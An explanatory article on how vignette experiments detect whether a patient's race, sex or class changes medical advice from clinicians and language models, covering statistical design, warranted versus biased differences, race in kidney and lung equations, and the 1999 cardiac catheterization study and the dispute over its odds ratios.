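# How a patient's stated race, sex or class changes medical advice from language models, and what experiments on clinicians teach about testing it

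## Demographic cues and the vignette method

Vignette experiments test whether a patient's race, sex or social class changes the medical advice they get. Researchers write one case, make versions of it that differ only in these traits, and compare the answers. They have done this with doctors and nurses for decades, and more recently with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

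*The effects of patient characteristics on ADHD diagnosis and treatment* is a typical example. The researchers wrote four three-paragraph cases about children and asked primary care physicians to choose a diagnosis and a treatment from a set of options. The first line of each case introduced a child of a given age who was in the office for a visit. The researchers changed only whether that line described the child as White or African-American, and as privately insured or uninsured.

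If the physicians who read "African-American" chose medication less often than those who read "White", by more than chance would explain, then the first line changed some decisions, because nothing else on the page differed. This would not show which children got the better advice, since the doctors might be undertreating the Black children or overmedicating the White ones. It also would not show the size of the gap in real clinics. And the difference would count as bias only if the child's race gave no medical reason for a different answer. Some patient attributes do give such a reason for some diseases.

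The doctors' motives would also remain unknown. *Implicit bias in healthcare professionals* (FitzGerald and Hurst, 2017) reviews 25 articles that used vignettes this way and calls the approach "the assumption method". Researchers who use it assume that most clinicians want to disregard race. When the answers differ anyway, they infer that processes outside the clinicians' intention or awareness played some part, but the vignettes do not measure those processes.

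A study that finds no difference may also have missed a bias because of how it asked the question. *The use of experimental vignette studies to identify drivers of variations* (Sheringham, Kuhn and Burt, 2021) describes a 2008 experiment in which Dutch paediatricians read about children of Dutch, Moroccan or Turkish background. When the doctors gave spontaneous judgements, the child's ethnicity affected how likely they were to mention autism. When the researchers prompted them to consider autism, the effect disappeared.

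### Disparities in care and biased decisions

A disparity in care is any difference in the care that groups receive, whatever the cause. Bias in a decision is a narrower concept, meaning that a decision-maker treats two patients differently because of the groups they belong to, without a clinical reason.

Health disparities can arise even when doctors treat rich and poor patients alike. FitzGerald and Hurst give an example from Switzerland, where health insurance is mandatory and people can lower their yearly premium by accepting a higher deductible, the amount they pay before the insurer pays anything. Someone short of money may choose the high deductible and then put off seeing a doctor because of the cost. If that person has a serious illness, it is diagnosed late, so poor patients end up with worse health.

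Records of actual care are a poor guide to how much any one decision-maker contributed to a disparity. In the UK, older patients and patients in adverse socioeconomic circumstances report delays in cancer diagnosis more often than others do. Sheringham and colleagues list the usual explanations for such gaps as what providers think and do, what patients expect and do, and how the two reach decisions together. A late diagnosis might begin with a patient who waited, a practice with no free appointments, a conversation that went badly or a doctor who did not refer, and the date in the hospital database doesn't show which.

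Analysts try to address this by comparing patients whose records match on factors such as age, symptoms and insurance, but they can only match on what was recorded. Physicians seem to under-report what they do, possibly because they lack the time. Even recordings of consultations are incomplete, because audio misses body language and video misses whatever happens off camera. A patient who declined an operation and one who was never offered it can look identical in the data.

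A more serious problem is that the doctor whose judgement is in question usually wrote the notes. If she took one patient's pain less seriously and recorded it as mild, an analyst who adjusts for recorded pain will compare that patient with patients whose pain really was mild. Their treatment will match, so the bias will not show in the results.

A randomised vignette removes these difficulties. The researcher writes the symptoms, so they are the same for everyone. No patient has to travel, pay or agree to anything. The researcher assigns the versions to doctors at random, so each group has roughly equal numbers of strict, tired and recently trained doctors. In the ADHD experiment, software randomly chose the child's race and insurance status each time a physician opened the case. Any gap in the answers beyond what chance would produce must then come from the words that varied. The method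 sacrifices realism, and critics have objected to this for as long as people have used it.

### The parts of an experiment

A vignette is a short patient case, invented or adapted, about which a clinician or a model must make a decision. Text is the cheapest format, but many experiments use others. Of the 21 that Sheringham and colleagues reviewed, six used text, six pictures and six video, while three had clinicians deal with a simulated patient face to face, by telephone or online. The best-known study, from 1999, used films of actors describing chest pain.

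A demographic cue is any information in the case that signals race, sex, class, sexual orientation, religion or something similar, whether stated or implied. *Ethnic bias amongst medical students in Aotearoa/New Zealand* reports an experiment that used both kinds of cue. One version of the case described the patient as Māori and named him Mr Wiremu, and the other described him as New Zealand European and named him Mr Williams.

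A demographic cue can convey more than the trait being tested. "Uninsured" indicates a payment problem but also suggests poverty, and a photograph shows a face, an age and a haircut along with a skin colour. Sheringham and colleagues warn that if a study uses one actor and one actress, participants may react to those two individuals rather than to gender. They recommend using several people for each group. Cues also have to suit the place where the study is run. In a Swiss experiment that FitzGerald and Hurst cite, physicians in the German-speaking part of the country made worse treatment decisions for fictional Serbian patients but showed no significant bias against fictional Ghanaian patients. An American design that compared only black and white patients would have missed the bias against Serbian patients.

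Two versions of a case that differ only in the cue form a counterfactual pair. The pair is called counterfactual because comparing the two versions shows what the decision would have been if the patient had been someone else.

Two versions of a case that differ only in a demographic cue can show a gap in advice, but not which version's cue caused it. For example, if doctors refer 60% of patients labelled White to a specialist and 50% of patients labelled Black, the label "Black" may have lowered the rate or the label "White" may have raised it. To find out, researchers add a control version of the case without the type of cue being tested. If doctors also refer 60% of the unlabelled patients, that suggests the label "Black" lowered the rate. However, readers who aren't told a patient's race may still imagine one, and the control then measures their answer for the patient they imagined.

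Often more than one patient attribute matters, and these attributes are correlated in ordinary life. For example, an American doctor who reads that a child is Black may guess that the family is poor. A factorial design combines every level of several factors so that researchers can separate the effect of each. The ADHD experiment combined two races with two insurance statuses, which made four versions of each case. Every physician read four cases, so there were 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible sets. Insured and uninsured children appeared equally often, on average, under each racial label, so insurance status could not explain a difference between the labels.

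The design can also show when the effect of one cue depends on another. In a 2010 American experiment that FitzGerald and Hurst summarise, 524 health care providers decided whether to recommend intrauterine contraception. Among patients of high social status, race and ethnicity made no difference. Among patients of low status, the providers recommended it more often to Black and Latina women than to white women. An experiment with only high-status patients would have missed this difference, and one that varied race without mentioning class would have averaged the effects across classes.

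The vignette method can also test factors that have nothing to do with prejudice. *Relative importance and interactions of factors influencing low-value care provision* describes an experiment in which Swedish primary care physicians read a fixed statement that new guidelines advised against a practice. The researchers randomly varied six other factors, including the patient's age, whether the patient asked for the practice and how much time it would take.

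### One version for each doctor

Most experiments that look for bias in clinicians use a between-subjects design, in which each doctor sees one version of a case and researchers compare groups of doctors. This design helps hide the study's purpose. Few people will volunteer attitudes that they recognise as biased, as Sheringham and colleagues note, and a doctor who reads about Mr Wiremu and then about an otherwise identical Mr Williams will quickly work out what the study is for. The recruitment letter, the funder's name or a suggestive list of answers can also reveal the purpose.

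Secrecy has a statistical cost. Nobody ever learns what a particular doctor would have done with the other version, so the experiment can only compare averages. Suppose the invented figures above came from 200 doctors, 100 for each version. The gap is 10 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how far such a gap tends to wander by chance, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.07, or 7 points.

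If the label had no effect, a gap at least this wide in either direction would still occur by chance about 15 times in 100. With 200 doctors for each version, the standard error falls to about 5 points, and chance would produce such a gap fewer than 5 times in 100, the usual threshold for taking a result seriously. Small studies are common because busy doctors are hard to recruit, and they can easily miss a real effect of this size.

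Opposite biases can also cancel out in an average. If ten doctors favour one group and ten favour the other equally strongly, the experiment shows no average gap, though twenty patients would have got different advice had they been in the other group.

Some researchers collect more answers from each doctor by showing several different cases. In the ADHD experiment, a physician might read about a White child in one case and a Black child in the next, but never saw the same case twice. Researchers who do this must account for the similarity among one doctor's answers, because treating them as independent would overstate how certain the result is.

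### Every version for one model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, well, and then trains it further to give useful answers. When someone types a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. The software picks one, adds it and repeats the process. It usually picks at random according to those probabilities, so a word with a probability of 70% comes up about seven times in ten. One different word near the start can change the rest of the answer, so the same question about chest pain may bring advice to go to an emergency department on one run and to see a doctor this week on the next. Developers can reduce the randomness, but tiny differences in how the computers do their arithmetic may still alter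 an answer. A cue such as "uninsured" enters this calculation like any other word in the question, and researchers have to measure whether it shifts the advice and by how much.

Researchers can measure the effect of a patient's stated identity on a language model in a way that is impossible with people. A model that starts a new conversation, with any memory feature switched off, retains nothing from the previous one. The usual design is therefore within-model, meaning that the same model answers every version of the case many times. It cannot detect the purpose by comparing Mr Wiremu with Mr Williams, because each conversation contains only one of them, although a single case that makes a point of the patient's race might still look like a test. The researcher can estimate how often the model refers the White patient and the Black patient in each case separately, whereas an experiment on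 doctors usually has to pool cases. Repeating each version is easy, and it is necessary because a single changed answer may be due to chance.

One hundred runs of a model and 100 doctors are samples of different things, although the standard error is calculated the same way. Researchers can learn about a profession from 100 doctors if those who replied resemble those who did not. For this reason, Sheringham and colleagues gave sampling and response rates the most weight when they scored the quality of vignette studies. One hundred runs describe how one model responds to one case in one wording, and more runs only make that description more precise. To learn about a model's medical advice in general, researchers need many cases and many phrasings, and to learn about models in general they need many models.

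### Who asks language models for medical advice

OpenAI said in July 2026 that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, up from 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. In a June survey of 3,488 American adults, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose. A quarter of all adults use them to find out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor.

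People who get medical advice from AI don't always see a doctor afterwards who could correct it. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that 58% of adults who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year later followed up with a doctor or other provider. The polling company Gallup found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit in the past 30 days because of what the AI told them, which it projects to about 14 million American adults. The Gallup figure is probably rough because it relies on people's own accounts of why they skipped a visit.

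Clinicians also ask AI medical questions. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports on OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinical questions. Its monthly active users among American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About 52% of their queries concerned clinical decisions, and users often asked about areas outside their own specialty. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, over 80% of 1,692 physicians used AI at work, though much of that use was for paperwork. Nearly 40% used it to summarise research and standards of care.

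Patients and clinicians supply demographic cues in different ways. A doctor tends to open with the patient's age and sex, much as a vignette does. A patient may mention a husband, a church or a lost job in passing, or write in a way that hints at schooling or a first language. Chatbots can now also get cues from medical records, without anyone typing them. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets users in the United States connect their records to the chatbot, and an American medical record normally gives the patient's sex and often the patient's race.

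## When a patient's identity should change the advice

Some demographic cues are useful medical information. A woman of 25 with sudden pain in her lower abdomen may have a pregnancy growing outside the womb, and her doctor should test for it. A man of 25 with the same pain needs different tests. This is a warranted difference, meaning a difference in advice that clinical evidence about the attribute justifies.

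### Base rates and treatment thresholds

When an attribute changes the risk of a disease, Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. In its odds form the rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the chance that the patient has the disease divided by the chance that the patient does not, both estimated before a new finding. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the finding is among people with the disease than among people without it.

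Suppose that among patients with a certain complaint, 10% of those from one group and 20% of those from another have a particular disease. The doctor then finds a sign with a likelihood ratio of 5. The probability of disease rises to about 36% for a patient from the first group (the odds go from 1/9 to 5/9) and to about 56% for a patient from the second (from 1/4 to 5/4).

If a treatment brings a benefit b to people with the disease and a harm h to people without it, treating is worthwhile on average when the probability of disease exceeds h/(h + b). With h = 9 and b = 11, the threshold is 45%. The doctor should treat the patient with a 56% probability of disease and hold off treating the patient with a 36% probability, even though they have the same symptoms and signs.

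If the doctor uses a test with a likelihood ratio of 50 instead of the sign, the probabilities become about 85% and 93%. Both are far above the threshold, so the two patients should get the same treatment, and a doctor who treated only one would need another reason.

Identity should therefore matter most in ambiguous cases and hardly at all in clear ones. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) found roughly this pattern in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, which tested ten models, all older than the current generation, on 1,152 written cases. When a case plainly described anorexia nervosa, the models diagnosed it almost every time, whoever the patient was. When the researchers made the symptoms ambiguous, the models diagnosed major depression in 25% of White patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latino patients.

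Even so, the models did not use the patient's sex correctly as evidence. Anorexia is far more common in women, so an ambiguous case is more likely to be anorexia when the patient is female. But the models diagnosed it in 17.5% of female patients and 29.8% of male ones. The size of the gaps is also hard to interpret, because the researchers asked for a single diagnosis. A model that gave depression a 51% probability would give the same answer as one that gave it 100%, so a small shift in probability could produce a large shift in answers.

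Base rates can also be wrong because of past missed diagnoses. McCalla and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians have historically missed anorexia in men, ethnic minorities and poorer patients. A doctor who took prior risks from those clinicians' records would underestimate the risk in these groups and go on missing the disorder, even if the calculations were correct.

### Prejudice, statistical discrimination and false beliefs

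Balsa and McGuire (2003) modelled three possible causes of unequal treatment: prejudice, which they defined as being less willing to interact with minority patients; clinical uncertainty; and stereotypes about patients' health-related behaviour. They showed that any of these could produce disparities, and that the effect of a policy depends heavily on which one is causing them.

Clinical uncertainty can make a patient's identity change a doctor's decision without any ill will. Economists call it statistical discrimination when a decision-maker uses facts about a group to fill gaps in what they know about an individual, as the doctor with the 45% threshold did. Poor communication can have a similar effect. *Statistical discrimination in health care* (2001) considers physicians who have a harder time understanding symptom reports from minority patients. Suppose two patients both have a prior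 risk of 20%, and a symptom report has a likelihood ratio of 5 when doctor and patient understand each other but only 2 when they don't. The first patient's probability rises to 56% and the second's to 33%, so with a 45% threshold only the first gets treated. A good interpreter might fix the communication problem. A written vignette would mostly miss it, because every doctor reads the same clear account.

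Even accurate statistical discrimination leaves some people worse off. In the first example, 36 of every 100 lower-risk patients with the sign have the disease, and the doctor treats none of them. If a better test exists, that is a good reason to order it before deciding.

Chandra and Staiger (2010), in *Identifying Provider Prejudice in Healthcare*, define prejudice as requiring a larger benefit before treating minority patients than before treating others. For example, a prejudiced doctor might recommend a treatment to most patients if it prolongs life by three months, but to minority patients only if it prolongs life by five. Let β be the extra benefit (possibly negative) that minority patients get from the treatment, and τ the extra benefit that doctors require before offering it to them. For patients who are otherwise alike, the gap in treatment depends on β − τ. A vignette experiment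 measures that gap but cannot separate β from τ, because nobody can follow up an invented patient to see how much the treatment helped.

So a finding of no gap can also hide prejudice. If women gain two months more than men from a treatment, but doctors require two more months of benefit before offering it to women, both sexes get it equally often but the women are still undertreated.

Researchers studying real patients can use outcomes to test for prejudice in doctors' decisions. If doctors require a larger expected benefit before treating one group, the treated members of that group should gain more than treated patients elsewhere who were equally likely to get the treatment. Chandra and Staiger found no sign of this among American heart attack patients. Women and Black patients received less treatment and benefited slightly less from it. This is evidence against prejudice when doctors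 decide whom to treat, but the wider health system could still disadvantage these patients. The two economists acknowledge that the lower benefit could result from slower ambulances or from treatments designed mainly for men.

Chandra and Staiger count a doctor who underestimates the benefit to minority patients as prejudiced too, because the patients are undertreated either way. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) treats false beliefs as a separate cause. This seems more useful, because accurate information can correct a false belief and may do little about dislike. In the paper's experiment, people acting as employers named the highest wage they would pay workers who had answered a series of questions. They offered Americans less than Indians, although the two groups had done equally well. When the researchers asked, the employers said they expected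 the Americans to have done much worse, and after seeing the true averages they adjusted their offers. An economist who assumed that the employers knew the facts would have mistaken this false belief for a dislike of Americans.

Medical experiments should therefore measure beliefs as well as decisions. Physicians who watched the 1999 chest-pain films, for example, also estimated the probability of heart disease. One can ask a language model for the same estimate, though its advice may not depend on the probability it states.

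### Where identical answers do harm

Computer scientists have a formal standard for treating people alike. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair towards a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Write A for the protected attribute, X for the other things observed about the person, and Ŷ(a′) for the prediction the person would have received if A had been a′, with unobserved background factors unchanged. Someone whose actual attribute is a gets a counterfactually fair prediction if

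P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every answer y and every value a′ that the attribute could take. Because the condition compares probabilities, a language model whose answers vary from run to run can still meet it.

A counterfactual pair is a narrower test than this definition requires, because it changes "White" to "Black" in a vignette and leaves every other word alone. Under the definition, changing a person's race also changes whatever race has caused in that person's life. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars, which members of one race buy more often although they have no more accidents. The insurer never looks at race, so editing the race on a form would not change the price, yet members of that race pay more. A medical model could similarly base its advice on a postcode or a type of insurance, and a test that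 swapped only the racial label would not detect this.

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone also has to choose the alternative world. If a Black patient had been born white, their income, school and doctor might have been different. The formula does not specify which of these to change.

The bigger difficulty in medicine is that some attributes do affect disease. Kusner and colleagues show that even a perfect prediction can fail their test if the attribute influences the true outcome. They consider this a strength. In their example, borrowers default on loans because prejudiced employers would not hire them, and a lender should not hold that against them. But a perfect forecast of ovarian cancer would also fail the test if sex were the protected attribute, and no patient would gain from a worse forecast. The definition lets users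 decide which attributes to protect, so a hospital could exempt sex, but it would have to make that choice separately for each decision.

Medical advice sometimes depends on ancestry that a racial label doesn't specify. About 1 in 30 people of Ashkenazi Jewish descent carry a gene variant for Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal childhood illness, compared with about 1 in 300 people in the general population. A couple with that ancestry who are planning a child should hear about the carrier test, but their doctor could not infer their ancestry from the label "White". Many clinics now offer everyone a broad panel of carrier tests so that they don't have to guess.

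A patient's circumstances can change the right advice even when the disease is the same. Unopened insulin belongs in a refrigerator, which a man sleeping on the street does not have. He also can't count on regular meals, so an insulin regimen that suits someone who eats on schedule may give him dangerously low blood sugar. Good advice for him would address storage and perhaps suggest a different insulin, but his homelessness is no reason to take his chest pain less seriously.

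### Race in kidney function equations

Doctors have long used race in routine calculations too, and whether they should is much less clear.

One calculation estimates the glomerular filtration rate, the amount of fluid the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring this rate requires giving the patient a marker substance and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it. Laboratories usually estimate it instead from blood creatinine, a waste product of muscle, and call the result eGFR. In earlier studies, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured filtration rate. A widely used 2009 equation therefore multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black.

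The multiplier could delay a Black patient's transplant. American patients with advanced kidney disease can start to accrue waiting time once their rate falls below 20 (*Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*). A creatinine level that gave a white patient an estimate of 18 gave a Black patient of the same age and sex almost 21, so only the white patient could start accruing time.

Critics also objected that race is a social category and that a single multiplier ignores differences among people who share a label. A task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a race-free equation, and in June 2022 the national transplant network required one for new listings. From 2023 the network also required hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black candidates already on the list. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black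 Individuals* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time by June 2025. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and no significant change among other candidates. Missing paperwork limited the benefit, and at the hospital studied in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 104 of 274 eligible patients lacked the laboratory records they needed.

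Removing race did not make the estimates more accurate overall. The equation's developers tested the old and new versions against measured filtration in 4,050 people. The old equation overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 units in Black participants and 0.5 in others. The new equation underestimated it by 3.6 in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others, so the difference in error between the groups more than doubled. Underestimating kidney function helps Black patients reach the transplant list sooner, but it also leads doctors to diagnose kidney disease in more people who may not have it.

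However, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* describes an English cohort in which removing the adjustment for Black patients did not significantly reduce accuracy among them. Perhaps "Black" covers a different mix of people there. The new creatinine equation was still less accurate for Black people than for white people, but the study found no such difference for equations that used cystatin C, another substance in the blood. As with the stronger test in the Bayes example, a patient's race adds less information when the measurement is better.

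### Race in lung function equations

A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out, and software compares the result with the value expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. After those adjustments, Black people's lung function is on average 12–15% lower than white people's, according to *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations*, and many equations lowered the expected value for Black patients accordingly. Suppose the expected value is 4 litres for a white man and 3.5 for a Black man of the same age and height. A reading of 3 litres is then 75% of the expected value for the white man and 86% for the Black man, so under a traditional cut-off of 80%, only the white man's result counts as abnormal.

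The main dispute is whether the lower average is healthy. If bad air or childhood poverty caused part of it, an equation that treats it as normal hides the damage. Researchers can check a kidney estimate against measured filtration, but no instrument measures what a person's lungs ought to be able to do, so they have to look at what happens to patients later. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites studies in which low lung function had similar implications for mortality across racial groups, and in which adjusting for race did not improve the prediction of clinical events. The case for removing race is therefore stronger for lung equations than for kidney equations, since the adjustment seems not to have made them any better at predicting the outcomes patients care about. The American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral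 equations in April 2023.

*Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (Diao, He and colleagues, 2024) estimated the effects of a full switch to race-free equations in the United States. According to a summary by Epocrates, a medical reference service, one category of impairment might become 141% more common among Black people and 69% less common among white people. Annual disability payments might rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for white veterans. The Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned the estimates, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*. Being classed as more impaired can also disqualify someone from a job such as firefighting.

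### Relevant, irrelevant and contested cues

Whether a cue should matter depends on the decision. It is relevant if good evidence shows that the attribute changes the risk of disease or the effects of treatment enough to alter the right answer, and irrelevant if the attribute makes no such difference. It is contested if informed people disagree about the evidence, or about whether a social label should stand in for something nobody has measured.

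| Cue | Decision | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Female sex | Whether to test for pregnancy in a 25-year-old with sudden abdominal pain | Relevant |
| Homelessness | Which insulin to prescribe and how to store it | Relevant |
| Homelessness | How urgently to examine someone with chest pain | Irrelevant |
| Race | What to diagnose when the symptoms plainly fit anorexia | Irrelevant |
| Race | How to estimate kidney function from creatinine alone | Contested |
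| Race | What lung function to regard as normal | Contested |

Any consistent difference in advice is a fault if the cue is irrelevant. When the cue is relevant, identical advice may be a fault, and so may a difference in the wrong direction, such as diagnosing anorexia more readily in men than in women. If the cue's relevance is disputed, a difference mostly shows which position the doctor's or model's advice follows, so researchers should report it separately and not score it as an error. Whether a cue is relevant can also change as medicine does. For example, a laboratory that uses cystatin C to estimate kidney function has much less reason to ask about race.

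## The 1999 cardiac catheterization experiment and the dispute over its numbers

By the late 1990s, several studies of American hospital records had found that Black patients and women with heart disease underwent fewer procedures than white patients and men, though the evidence on women was mixed. Researchers could not tell from such records how much of the difference was due to doctors. Schulman, Berlin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians’ Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization*, tried to measure this with filmed vignettes.

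Doctors in the experiment decided whether to refer a patient with chest pain for cardiac catheterization. In this procedure, a doctor threads a thin tube through an artery to the heart and releases dye so that blockages in the arteries that feed the heart muscle show up on an X-ray. The X-rays help doctors decide whether the patient needs a balloon to widen an artery, a bypass operation or neither.

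### Eight actors and 144 cases

The experiment used a full factorial design, with every combination of six factors. The patient was Black or white, male or female, 55 or 70 years old, and at low or high risk of heart disease based on blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. The patient also had one of three kinds of chest pain and one of three results on a stress test, which shows how well blood reaches the heart during exercise. This gave 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 144 cases.

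Eight actors played the patients, one for each combination of race, sex and age. Each recorded three scripts, one for each kind of pain, in the same studio. They wore identical gowns, made the same hand movements and faced a camera in the same position. Before the interview, a screen listed every 55-year-old as an assembly supervisor with private insurance, and every 70-year-old as a retired assembly supervisor with Medicare and a private supplement.

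The researchers set up a booth with six computers in the exhibit halls of two professional meetings and offered a gift of food to doctors who took part. They recruited 720 primary care physicians, 432 at one meeting and 288 at the other, and told them only that the study was about clinical decision making. Each physician saw one randomly assigned case, so five physicians saw each of the 144 versions and 180 saw each combination of race and sex.

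After watching the interview, the physician estimated the probability that the patient had significant coronary disease and chose whether to order a stress test. The program then showed a stress test result, which was abnormal in every case. The physician estimated the probability again and decided whether to refer the patient for catheterization.

Before the stress test, the physicians put the average probability of disease at 69% for men and 64% for women, a difference in line with how common the disease is in each sex. They gave slightly higher estimates for Black patients than for white patients, but chance could explain that gap. They ordered stress tests a little more often for Black patients (98%) than for white patients (93%). After they saw the abnormal result, their average estimates were between 86% and 88% for men, women, Black patients and white patients.

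Yet the physicians referred 90.6% of the men and 84.7% of the women for catheterization. They also referred 90.6% of the white patients and 84.7% of the Black patients.

Base rates cannot easily explain these gaps. The physicians thought disease about equally likely in every group, and the probability was so high that a difference of a few percentage points should hardly have affected the decision to refer. Doctors might still refer fewer women if they believed women benefit less from the treatments that follow catheterization. Schulman and colleagues considered this explanation because some data suggested that women did worse after bypass surgery and balloon treatment, but they could not see why it would reduce referrals for Black women and not white women.

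### How 7% became 40%

The article's summary reported an odds ratio of 0.6 both for women compared with men and for Black patients compared with white patients, but it left out the referral rates. Journalists turned this into "40% less likely". Satel collected some of the coverage in *Health and Medical Care*. The television programme *Nightline* described the doctors' routine conduct as racist behaviour, and *The Economist* ran the headline "Health Care: It's Better If You're White".

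In July 1999 the same journal, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published *Misunderstandings about the Effects of Race and Sex on Physicians' Referrals for Cardiac Catheterization*, a critique by Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and H. Gilbert Welch. One of their objections, according to the Dartmouth Medical School press release *Dartmouth Researchers Urge Caution in Communicating Results to Public* (1999), was that readers had mistaken odds for probabilities.

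The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For white patients the odds of referral were 0.906/0.094, or 9.64, and for Black patients they were 0.847/0.153, or 5.54. The two ways of comparing the groups give

odds ratio = 5.54 / 9.64 = 0.57

risk ratio = 0.847 / 0.906 = 0.93.

The first number is close to the published 0.6, which also adjusts for the other factors in the experiment. The second number matches what most people mean by "less likely", and by that measure Black patients were about 7% less likely than white patients to be referred. If they had been 40% less likely, the physicians would have referred only about 54% of them.

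The two ratios are linked by a simple formula, where p₁ is the probability in the group of interest and p₀ the probability in the comparison group:

odds ratio = risk ratio × (1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁).

When an event is rare, the last fraction is close to 1 and the two ratios nearly agree. If a disease affects 1% of one group and 0.6% of another, both ratios are about 0.6. Here the event was very common, so the fraction was 0.094/0.153, or 0.61, and it accounted for almost all of the apparent 40% difference.

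Researchers still have a good reason to use odds ratios. Schulman and colleagues analysed their data with logistic regression, the usual method for estimating how several factors affect a yes-or-no outcome. It uses odds because they remain valid when multiplied by any positive number, whereas multiplying a probability can push it above 100%. The mistake was to report the odds ratio without the referral rates in the summary, which most readers would not read past. The rates did appear in a table inside the article.

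Some reporters made a larger error. *Race and sex influence catheterization referral* (1999), in a trade publication for clinicians, reported that Black women were referred at 40% of the rate for white men. That would be a referral rate of about 36%, but the actual rate was more than twice as high.

The risk ratio, too, is disputable, because it depends on which event is counted. About 9% of white patients and 15% of Black patients were not referred, so Black patients were 7% less likely to be referred and 63% more likely not to be. Satel likewise notes that the chance of not being referred was in fact about 40% lower for white men. Someone who thinks all these patients needed the procedure will care most about those who were not referred, and will not find 7% a fair description. The absolute difference avoids this problem because it is 6 percentage points whichever event is counted.

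### The effect on Black women

The race and sex comparisons produced identical figures because both gaps came from the lower referral rate for Black women. A Dartmouth Medical School release gives the rate as 91% for white men, Black men and white women. Women as a whole averaged 84.7%, so the rate for Black women must have been about 79% (the release gives 78%). Black women were counted in the averages for both Black patients and women, so their lower rate reduced both.

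About 17 of the 180 doctors who saw a white man did not refer him, and the numbers were the same for Black men and white women. About 38 of the 180 who saw a Black woman did not refer her. The roughly 21 additional doctors who did not refer a Black woman account for both of the published gaps.

Schulman and colleagues had disclosed this. Their summary gave an odds ratio of 0.4 for Black women compared with white men, and they wrote that the findings were most striking for Black women. The body of the article also reported odds ratios of 1.0 for Black men and for white women, meaning no difference from white men. But they put the separate effects of race and sex first and concluded that race and sex "independently influence" how doctors manage chest pain, which implies that Black men are also disadvantaged.

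The critics described the data correctly, but 720 doctors were too few to settle whether the effect is really confined to Black women. The usual check is an interaction test, which here measures whether race made a bigger difference for one sex than for the other. It gave P = 0.06, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. This means that if the effect of race had been the same for both sexes, a difference at least this large would have turned up about 6 times in 100.

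The table shows why the test was so close. The right-hand column gives the referral rates expected if being Black and being female each multiplied the odds of referral by the same amount. These expected rates are calculated from the overall rates and ignore the other factors.

| Patient | Doctors who referred | Expected from separate effects |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 91% | 93% |
| Black man | 91% | 88% |
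| White woman | 91% | 88% |
| Black woman | 79% | 81% |

No row differs by more than 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for Black men, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from an odds ratio of 0.5 to 2.1, or referral rates of roughly 83% to 95%. The experiment gave no evidence that doctors refer Black men less often, but it could easily have missed a gap of several points.

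Justman (2025), in *Theory vs. Evidence*, thinks the result for Black women discredits the whole interpretation. He calls the idea of an automatic bias against Black women but not Black men "ludicrous". This seems too quick, because biases can attach to combinations of traits. In the American contraception experiment of 2010, for example, race made a difference only among patients of low social status. Schulman and colleagues also cited studies of hospital records in which nonwhite women had the lowest rates of heart procedures. Justman is more convincing when he says that a theory of unconscious bias explains little if it can fit any pattern of results, and nobody predicted this one. The researchers' stated hypothesis was only that race and sex would affect referrals.

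### Whether more referrals mean better care

Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch also objected to the assumption that a referral was the right answer. According to a February 1999 item in California Healthline's *MINORITY HEALTH*, Schulman had told *USA Today* that all the patients should have been referred on their symptoms alone. The critics saw no basis for treating anything less than catheterization as inappropriate.

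Catheterization is invasive. It can cause bleeding and, rarely, a stroke or a heart attack, and its findings often lead to further procedures with their own risks. In *Avoiding the Unintended Consequences of Growth in Medical Care*, Fisher and Welch asked how more medical care might leave people worse off. The number of cardiologists in the United States had doubled in the previous two decades.

The objection is weaker here than it would be in many vignette studies because every patient had chest pain and an abnormal stress test, and the physicians thought that nearly nine in ten had significant disease. Still, as with any vignette, the result does not show whether the doctors referred too few Black women, 21% of whom went without a referral, or too many of everyone else. In either case, something other than the medical facts affected the decision, so the objection makes it uncertain who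 was harmed, but not whether the doctors treated patients differently.

### One actor for each kind of patient

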